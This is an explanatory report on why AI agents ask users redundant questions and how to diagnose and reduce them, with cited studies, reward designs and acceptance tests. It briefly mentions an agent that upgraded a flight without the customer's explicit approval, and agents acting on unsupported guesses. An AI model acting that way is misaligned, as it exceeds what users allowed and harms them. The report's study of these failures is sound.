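In the remaining steps, the developer reruns the task from just before the question. Agents don't behave identically every time, so the developer first has to measure how often the question appears when nothing is changed. Suppose it appears in 10 of 20 unchanged reruns. If the true rate stayed at one half, the question would appear in three or fewer of another 20 runs only about 0.1% of the time, so a drop that large after a change would be convincing evidence that the change had an effect. A question that appears in 1 of 20 unchanged runs is too rare to diagnose on its own.

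The developer then moves the passage, word for word, closer to the point where the agent needs it, or removes unrelated material. If the agent stops asking, failed retrieval is the likely cause. But a passage that comes later may also seem more current, so moving it could resolve the agent's doubt about whether the information is up to date. Shortening the context could also resolve a doubt, by removing an old address for Grant that had made the agent unsure, so the shortened version should keep every competing value.

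Models use information less reliably in long contexts. *Slipstream* (2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as contexts grew, even though they still contained all the relevant information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance was 39% lower on average when instructions were spread over several turns than when they were complete from the start. In the multi-turn conversations, models often made assumptions early and attempted a final solution too soon.

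Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested newer models in conversations where the user adds details, corrects earlier ones and switches tasks. For example, the user might ask for a restaurant in New York and later change the location to Brooklyn. Each kind of change happens twice. By the last turn, the user has stated everything in the original problem, so the original grading method still works. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

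| Task | Complete request | Changing conversation |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% |
| Search | 65% | 57% |
| Software repair | 86% | 80% |

The mathematics conversations have at most seven user turns, so length alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The model also has to work out which statements still apply, so collecting the current details in one place may help more than cutting unrelated text. Some other drops in this study have nothing to do with finding facts. For example, GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software repair, where it often ran out of tool calls.

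Another way to shorten a conversation is to remove the model's earlier replies and keep everything the user wrote. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), this partly restored performance on multi-turn mathematics. In some cases, the model had invented a detail in one reply and relied on it in later turns. This version of step 3 is useful because it can't remove an answer or a competing value that the user supplied.

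All of these experiments measure wrong or failed answers. They make failed retrieval a plausible cause of redundant questions, but a model that fails to retrieve a fact may guess instead of asking.

### Step 4: Restate the fact as authoritative

If the agent still asks the question after step 3, the developer puts the passage back where it was and adds a statement that it is correct and current. In Grant's case, the statement might be "G ADDR2 is Grant's current address, and the user has confirmed it for this order." If the agent then stops asking, the likely cause was doubt about whether the information was correct or current.

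Repeating a fact also makes it more noticeable, so a second version should repeat it without any claim to authority. If this plain repetition also stops the question, the problem was probably failed retrieval. In the timing study by Gulati and colleagues, agents in SWE-Bench Pro had a success rate of 1.00 when they received an input detail in a separate message 10% of the way through, compared with 0.83 when the original prompt contained it. The separate message may have helped because it was more noticeable, but the samples are small and the difference isn't statistically significant.

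*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that performance improves when a second model rewrites the user's messages as explicit, well-structured instructions. The rewrite may help an agent both find a fact and trust it, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the agent had missed the fact or distrusted it.

The developer should also check whether the doubt was reasonable. If it was, the question falls under the exception that Zhu and colleagues make for new information and shouldn't be counted as redundant.

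Compaction can also give an agent good reason to doubt information it already has. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines 29 prompts that agent systems use to request summaries, and most of these prompts ask for decisions and next steps. An agent that continues from such a summary can't tell whether a statement is a plan the summarising model wrote or a fact established by a tool or file. If the summary reads "send Grant's parcel to G ADDR2", the address could be the user's choice or the summariser's guess. The agent should reopen the task file if it can, and asking is sensible if it can't.

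### Step 5: Change only the instruction about asking

For the last step, the developer restores the original context and changes only what the prompt says about questions. For example, the developer might remove a warning about missing information, such as the one that appears in both LHAW's prompt and the timing study's. If the agent then stops asking, the prompt was pushing it to ask. If it still asks under a neutral prompt, the habit may come from training, and the developer can test this by running the same context with a version of the model from before that training.

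Instructions from the user need the same scrutiny. As described earlier, Li and colleagues found a large difference in how often agents asked, depending on whether the user wanted to review an action or wanted the agent to act. If a developer changes the system prompt but leaves "check with me first" in the user's message, the agent is still being told to ask.

A ban on questions is a poor test of why the agent asked, because it would stop all questions whatever their cause, including necessary ones. The developer should also try the new wording on a version of the task that leaves out the fact, to check that the agent still asks when it needs to.

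Adding an instruction to search first can also mislead about why the agent asked. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) includes "Do not ask about data retrievable from tools" and "Do not repeat previous questions." If adding these lines stops a redundant question, the agent may have looked again and found the answer. That would suggest that its earlier retrieval failed, not that the old prompt pressured it to ask.

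An experiment in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) shows how much one sentence can matter. An information elicitation agent interviews someone to learn as much valuable information as possible. In the simulation, a model scores seven opinions the interviewee might hold. Each score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked in the prompt whether the opinion provides valuable information about the person's views. A program then picks the highest-scoring opinion to ask about next, and the interviewee confirms each chosen opinion with probability one half.

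The prompt includes a history of the opinions the interviewee has already confirmed or not confirmed on that topic. The original version also contains the sentence "Repeated information makes it less valuable." De Lima and Yang compared it with a neutral version without that sentence. The table shows average scores for opinions that closely resemble one the interviewee has already confirmed.

| Model | Original prompt, no history | Original prompt, with history | Neutral prompt, no history | Neutral prompt, with history |
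|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.823 | 0.257 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.865 | 0.634 | 0.877 | 0.915 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.931 | 0.708 | 0.950 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.979 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.631 | 0.736 | 0.940 | 0.947 |

Adding the history cut Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.57 under the original prompt but by only 0.01 under the neutral prompt. With the history, the model scored 0.257 under the original prompt and 0.887 under the neutral one. It could evidently recognise a repeated opinion, but it gave the repetition weight only when the prompt made repetition relevant. An agent can therefore ask for an answer that it could have found in its history, because nothing in the task leads it to compare its question with the history.

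The sentence also changed what the models chose to ask. With the original prompt, Qwen2.5-14B selected 21% of the opinions similar to confirmed ones when it had no history and 4% when it had a history. The two smallest models in the table didn't score repetition lower even when the prompt mentioned it, so they may lack the ability to do so.

This experiment provides only limited evidence about agents. The models scored ready-made opinions and didn't write questions. A repeated opinion is still information about a person's views, so a high score under the neutral prompt isn't clearly a mistake. De Lima and Yang also tested only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, which may depend more on such reminders than the strongest current agents do.

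### A hundred invented questions

Suppose a developer takes 100 redundant questions from one agent through the five steps. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that every question that reaches step 3 appears in at least half of the unchanged reruns.

| Step | Questions tested | Result | Number | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | The agent hadn't opened the source | 22 | Unread source |
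| 1 | 78 | A summary had dropped the answer | 8 | Failed retrieval |
| 2 | 70 | The agent can't quote the answer | 18 | Failed retrieval |
| 3 | 52 | The question stops when the fact moves | 14 | Failed retrieval |
| 4 | 38 | The question stops after a plain repetition | 4 | Failed retrieval |
| 4 | 34 | The question stops only after an authoritative statement | 11 | Doubt |
| 5 | 23 | The question stops under a neutral prompt | 17 | Pressure from the prompt |
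| 5 | 6 | The question continues under a neutral prompt | 6 | Possibly a trained habit |

Failed retrieval accounts for 44 of the 100 questions. A developer who stopped after the self-answer test would know only that the agent could answer 52 of its own questions, and might blame the prompt or the training rewards for all 52. The later steps attribute 18 of those to failed retrieval.

The table may also understate the effect of the prompt, because it assigns each question to the first cause that fits. Suppose the developer reruns the 22 questions about unopened files with the neutral prompt, and in 15 cases the agent opens the file and asks nothing. The prompt then contributed to 32 questions, almost twice the number in the table. To measure such overlaps, the developer can take a random sample of the questions, try every change on each one, and report how many questions each change stops.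 These numbers may add up to more than the sample size, because several changes can stop the same question.

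## Reducing redundant questions while keeping the necessary ones

A remedy for redundant questions has to address the reason the agent asked them.

| Why the agent asked | What may help |
|---|---|
| It hadn't opened the file with the answer | Software that searches the context before sending a question |
| It had read the answer but didn't find it again | The same search, or a running record of known facts |
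| It doubted the answer | A record that includes each fact's source and date |
| Its prompt favoured asking | A more specific instruction |
| Its training favoured asking | A reward that takes redundant questions into account |

Changing the reward requires access to the model's training. Anyone who builds software around a finished model can use the other remedies.

### A reward in four stages

Vijayvargiya and colleagues designed a reward that checks for redundancy before anything else. During reinforcement learning, CLARITI writes eight sets of questions about each shortened bug report. A model judge, Qwen3 32B, then gives each set four scores:

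- **Non-redundancy** is 1 − (redundant questions / total questions).
- **Diversity** is 1 − (similar questions / total questions). A question is similar if it resembles another in the same set or in a recent set about a different bug.
- **User answerability** is the share of questions that the judge can answer from the full bug report.
- **Task relevance** is the average weight of the questions, where the weight depends on the kind of information each one requests.

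A set that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity is not considered further. The reward for every other set is the average of its four scores.

The team derived the weights from 700 shortened bug reports by estimating how strongly each kind of information predicted a successful repair. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative. The paper gives two different sets of weights. The example below uses the set that better reproduces the published relevance scores, with weights from 1.0 for errors to 0.23 for outside references.

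Suppose the report states that the build fails with exit code 1, and the model asks these four questions:

| Question | Non-redundancy | Diversity | Answerability | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exit code does the build return? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| What is the full error message? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which Python version are you using? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
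| In what order does the middleware run? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Whole set | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The question about the Python version scores 0 for diversity because, in this example, the model recently asked the same thing about another bug. The middleware question scores 0 for answerability because the user can't see the order.

The redundant question scores higher than two of the questions that ask for something new, because it gets no marks for non-redundancy but full marks for everything else. Removing it would raise the set's reward only from 0.762 to 0.766. Adding a question like it would raise the reward of any set that averages less than 0.75, as long as no more than half of the questions were then redundant. Many sets probably averaged less than that, since the mean reward rose from about 0.2 to about 0.6 over 200 training steps, although that mean includes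 rejected sets.

Developers could fix this by giving a redundant question zero on all four measures. The set in the example would then score 0.57, and removing the redundant question would raise it to 0.77.

The threshold is also lenient. A set of four otherwise perfect questions scores 1.00 with no redundant questions, 0.94 with one and 0.88 with two. The judge rejects the set only once three are redundant. A low threshold may be useful early in training, when most sets fail the check and a stricter rule would leave the model with few successes to learn from. Developers could raise it later.

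### Why redundancy comes first

Vijayvargiya and colleagues put non-redundancy first because redundant questions score well on answerability. Diversity comes next because a question such as "Which version are you using?" is new and answerable for many bugs, so a model could learn to ask it every time without reading the bug report.

The order of the checks affects the reward only for rejected sets, which get no credit for answerability or relevance. A set that passes both thresholds gets the same reward in any order, because the four scores have equal weight. The order also saves work, because the judge can skip the remaining checks once it rejects a set. During training, the model's scores improved in roughly the same order: non-redundancy, then diversity, then answerability and relevance. The team attributes this to the difficulty of predicting what the user knows.

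### What the reward achieved

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI on 250 shortened bug reports. CLARITI asked its questions before a separate coding agent began work, and a simulated user answered them from the full report. A repair counted as successful if it passed all the project's tests. The values in the table's last column are approximate because they are products of the two columns before it.

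| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug | Share answerable | Answerable questions per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% | 1.9 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% | 1.1 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% | 0.9 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% | 0.9 |
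| Full report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | – | – |

The coding agent fixed three more bugs with CLARITI's questions than with GPT-5's, a difference too small to show that CLARITI's questions are better. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. Its questions also recovered about three quarters of the performance the agent lost when the reports were shortened.

About 63% of CLARITI's questions still weren't answerable by the team's definition, meaning that either the full report didn't contain the answer or the shortened report already did. The test results don't separate these two cases, so we don't know how many redundant questions remained. The reward as a whole produced an efficient questioner, but without results from a version that lacks the redundancy check, we can't tell how many redundant questions that check removed.

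The two versions the team did test show that the other parts of the reward matter. Without the answerability reward, the coding agent did little better than with no questions at all. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. This may be part of the explanation, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. The version without the relevance reward also produced about 0.9 answerable questions per bug, yet the agent fixed 32.0% of the bugs. The topics of the questions must have mattered too. Of CLARITI's questions, 26% were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

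### Rewarding an agent for asking nothing

An agent that already has complete information should ask nothing, but the four-stage reward is undefined when there are no questions. Three of its formulas divide by the number of questions and the fourth averages over them, and the paper gives no separate rule for this case. A program might score an empty set of questions as zero, or it might give full marks for non-redundancy and diversity and zero for the rest, for a total of 0.5.

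Both values are too low as rewards for silence when the task is complete. An unanswerable question about an error can earn 0.75, because it is new, distinct and relevant. If developers added complete bug reports to the training data, the agent would earn more by asking such a question than by staying silent. Developers would need to give silence the highest reward when nothing is missing, and a low reward when the task needs a detail the agent doesn't have.

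CLARITI asked nothing about the matplotlib bug discussed earlier (matplotlib-26208), a fault in a chart with two sets of axes. GPT-5 Nano asked, among other things, whether the fault still occurred when numbers or dates replaced the text labels. GPT-5 asked about that too, and about the chart's internal limits. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that asking nothing was better than asking low-quality questions like these.

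That is true if no better question was available. But the report had lost some of its information, and the example doesn't show whether the coding agent fixed the bug without asking for that information. The labels are also doubtful, because the judge labeled GPT-5 Nano's question about numbers or dates redundant, while the paper's commentary describes all of GPT-5's questions as unanswerable. CLARITI avoided some poor questions here, but it may also have failed to ask a necessary one.

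A reward can also be based on labels that mark which queries need a question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model called CIGAsk with a reward for replies that make the correct answer more probable. The model also received a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and a penalty of 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. In a test on financial tables, CIGAsk asked about 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones, compared with 17% and 4% for a version trained without the bonus and penalties. Only about 16% of the dataset's queries are ambiguous, so at these rates about 60% of the queries CIGAsk asks about would be clear.

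### Scoring each question separately

Scoring every question separately also prevents good questions from hiding redundant ones. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) contains software and database tasks, each with three to five "blockers", which are gaps or contradictions that the agent can't resolve without asking. During training, the agent earns 0.3 for a question about a blocker and loses 0.1 for a question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one. At the end, it also earns a reward equal to the share of blockers it found.

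A question about a stated fact matches no blocker, so asking it reduces the reward by 0.1, while staying silent carries no penalty. This discourages redundant questions, but the reward also encourages speculative ones. In a task with four blockers, finding one adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a match is above about 15%. A developer who wants fewer speculative questions could increase the penalty.

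Elfeki and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks. On 30 held-out tasks in each field, the trained model found more of the blockers, and a larger share of its questions were relevant. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Every task in the benchmark contains blockers, so these results don't show how often the trained model would ask when nothing was missing.

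*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* instead scores a question by how much it and its reply raise the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. In one example, a customer has asked to exchange a pair of shoes for grey leather ones in size 10. Asking whether the customer still wants the grey pair scores −0.05, asking how the customer will pay scores +0.65, and asking nothing scores 0.

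Rewarding only new information works well for redundant questions, but a required confirmation would usually earn little or no reward too, because it only restates the goal. In another case from the same paper, an agent broke the airline's rules by upgrading a flight without the customer's explicit approval. A developer who uses this kind of reward should therefore add a separate rule for confirmations.

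### Searching the context before sending a question

At run time, software can hold each of the agent's questions while it runs the context answerability check. If the check finds no answer, the software sends the question to the user. If the check finds one, the software returns the passage containing it to the agent instead. In Grant's case, Kimi K3 would have received the line with the confirmed address. This could help whether the agent never opened the file or read it and missed the line.

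The check will sometimes stop a necessary question, and repairing the resulting mistakes can take more time than the check saves. Suppose an agent asks 100 questions, 20 redundant and 80 necessary, and the check stops 16 of the redundant ones and four of the necessary ones. If answering a redundant question takes the user one minute and repairing a wrong guess takes 30, the check saves 16 minutes, but the repairs could take 120. To break even, the check could wrongly stop only about one in 150 necessary questions.

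The software should let the agent send the question again if the passage doesn't answer it. The agent could reply that two records conflict, or that the passage is about a different order. Wrongly stopping a question then adds a step instead of leading the agent to guess. Confirmations need a separate check that looks for the user's approval.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Model judges can find redundant questions after a run, so a similar judge could probably catch some of them before they reach the user. But the benchmarks above don't measure how many questions such a check would prevent or how often it would stop a necessary one. Like the judges described earlier, the check may also miss the same passages as the agent, especially in long contexts.

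### Keeping a record of known facts

Older dialogue systems often avoided repeated questions by filling in a form. A restaurant booking system, for example, had a slot for each detail it needed, such as the date, time and number of guests. It stored each value the user gave and asked only about slots that were still empty.

A modern agent can keep a similar record outside the conversation. It should include where each fact came from and whether anything contradicts it. For an order like Grant's, it might look like this, with the last three rows invented:

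| Detail | Value | Source | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | G ADDR2 | Task file | Use it |
| Payment card | Two different cards | Two account records | Ask which one |
| Gift note | None found | – | Ask only if the order needs one |
| Approval to buy | Given, up to £60 | User's message | Ask again if the price is higher |

Agents tend to lose approvals and preferences when a summary replaces the conversation, but the record would survive. Its sources and dates could also settle an agent's doubts. However, an error in the record will affect every later step, so the agent should be able to open the original source. The software must also update the record when the user changes their mind.

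The main difficulty is that a booking system's designers know all the slots in advance, whereas an agent often discovers what it needs during the task. Elfeki and colleagues showed this with Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks. Its questions covered about 61% of the blockers when it had full access to the database and other tools, but only about 11% when it had just the task description and the ability to ask questions. A form written at the start would probably miss many necessary questions, so the agent has to be able to add slots as it works. This result doesn't show whether such a form reduces redundant questions.

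### Giving more specific instructions

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification*, a separate model called a clarifier reads the conversation after each tool call and decides whether to ask the user a question. Its prompt tells it to ask one concise question about what the user wants, not to repeat questions, and not to ask for data that tools can retrieve.

The paper doesn't test these rules on their own, but its results suggest they aren't enough. An untrained Qwen3 1.7B clarifier took an average of 4.2 turns per task. After training with the reward for new information, it took 1.3, and the share of tasks completed rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. Larger untrained models took between 2.7 and 5.1 turns. The turn counts include all the clarifier's turns, so they don't show how many of its questions were redundant.

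De Lima and Yang's experiment, described earlier, provides better evidence that wording can help, since one sentence about repetition greatly changed how some models scored repeated opinions. An instruction for an agent might be: "Before asking, search the supplied files and earlier messages. Ask if you can't find the answer or if two sources disagree." This discourages redundant questions without discouraging questions in general.

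### What general discouragement costs

Pu and colleagues tested prompts that described the user as more or less available. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 tasks with missing details, three times for each version of the prompt. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, in which agents combine many different tools.

One version described a supervisor who was waiting to answer questions and told the agent not to guess. Another described a user who was busy but available. The last described an executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and told the agent to "make a reasonable assumption" about minor details. The score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent reached.

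| User in the prompt | Questions in 300 runs | Score | Gain over runs without questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive supervisor | 266 | 64.9% | 25.6 points |
| Busy but available user | 241 | 63.1% | 23.8 points |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% | 23.3 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% | 16.7 points |

The agent asked the executive 53% fewer questions than it asked the supervisor, but the gain from asking also fell by 35%. The average gain per question rose, which shows that the agent dropped some of its less useful questions, but it dropped useful ones as well.

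The loss was only half a point when the number of questions fell from 241 to 186, but 6.6 points when it fell from 186 to 124. This suggests that some questions can be cut with almost no loss, but that further cuts remove questions the agent needs. The exact pattern is uncertain because the results cover only one model and have no confidence intervals.

The agent also partly adjusted how often it asked to how much each task depended on the missing detail. With the supervisor, it asked an average of 0.99 questions per run on tasks that agents always failed without the detail. With the executive, it asked 0.22 on tasks where agents could reliably infer it. Even so, a general warning against interruptions suppressed some useful questions.

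Pu and colleagues don't report how many of the questions for each user were redundant, and every task was missing some information. The experiment therefore can't show whether the executive prompt reduced redundant questions. It does show that asking fewer questions overall is weak evidence of improvement.

### What HiL-Bench measures

HiL-Bench is a useful model for testing a remedy because it scores both needless and missed questions. It contains 300 tasks with 1,131 blockers, which people wrote and reviewed. Agents can put questions to a simulated colleague, which gives the missing information if a question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

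Its main score, Ask-F1, combines the precision of the agent's questions with its recall of the blockers:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Asking about everything is a poor strategy under Ask-F1. If a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions to resolve four of them, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

An agent that doesn't ask for missing information is also unlikely to pass these tasks by luck. Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models that couldn't ask passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. In EA-Bench, by contrast, more than a fifth of successes lacked support.

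The scoring needs four changes before it can measure redundant questions:

- **Give redundant questions their own label.** HiL-Bench's precision treats a question about a stated fact the same as a vague question or one the agent could have answered with its tools. Confirmations that match no blocker also count as irrelevant.
- **Count repeated questions.** By the published formula, every question about a blocker counts as relevant, even if the agent has already resolved it. An agent with one relevant and one irrelevant question has a precision of 50%. If it repeats the relevant question three times, its precision rises to 80%. The training reward penalizes these repeats, but Ask-F1 doesn't.
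- **Include complete tasks.** Recall has no value when there are no blockers, and Elfeki and colleagues report no question counts for the runs in which agents had all the information from the start.
- **Report the errors separately.** On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both had a precision of 54.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 found 61.2% of the blockers and GPT-5.4 found 22.7%. A remedy that reduced one error and increased the other could leave their combined score unchanged.

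The simulated colleague also makes mistakes. Elfeki and colleagues compared its judgements with human labels and found that it recognised 91% of relevant questions, so it rejected about one in eleven of them. An agent has good reason to reword a wrongly rejected question and ask again. Testers should check a sample of rejected questions by hand.

### An acceptance test

An acceptance test, which checks whether a remedy is good enough to use, needs pairs of tasks that are identical except that one version omits a detail the agent needs and can't find elsewhere or easily guess. The length of a prompt shouldn't reveal which version it is.

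The tester runs the agent on both versions, with and without the remedy, and reports three counts:

- **Redundant questions**, which the tester finds with the context answerability check in both versions.
- **Missed necessary questions**, which are missing details that the agent never requested.
- **Unsupported guesses**, which are missing details for which the agent acted on a value that neither the context nor the user had given it.

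The last two differ because an agent that doesn't ask may still avoid guessing. For instance, it might leave a field blank, or stop and report that the information is missing. The tester should look for guesses in successful runs as well as failed ones, and record inferable and confirmation questions separately.

Here are invented results for 100 pairs of tasks, each missing one detail in the underspecified version:

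| | No remedy | General instruction to ask less | Search before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant questions, complete tasks | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| Redundant questions, underspecified tasks | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Missed necessary questions | 20 | 38 | 21 |
| Unsupported guesses | 15 | 31 | 16 |

Both remedies remove about two thirds of the redundant questions. The general instruction nearly doubles the missed questions and more than doubles the guesses, so it should fail the test. The search leaves the numbers of missed questions and guesses almost unchanged.

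The tester should set the limits before seeing the results and weigh each guess by the harm it could do. A team might accept a small rise in guesses about the colour of a spreadsheet heading but none in guesses about which account to charge.

A hundred pairs may also be too few to show that a remedy is safe. Suppose the search caused the agent to miss five questions it had asked before and to ask four it had missed. The net rise in missed questions is one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about seven. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the upper limit would be about four points, which is low enough to rule out a rise of five.
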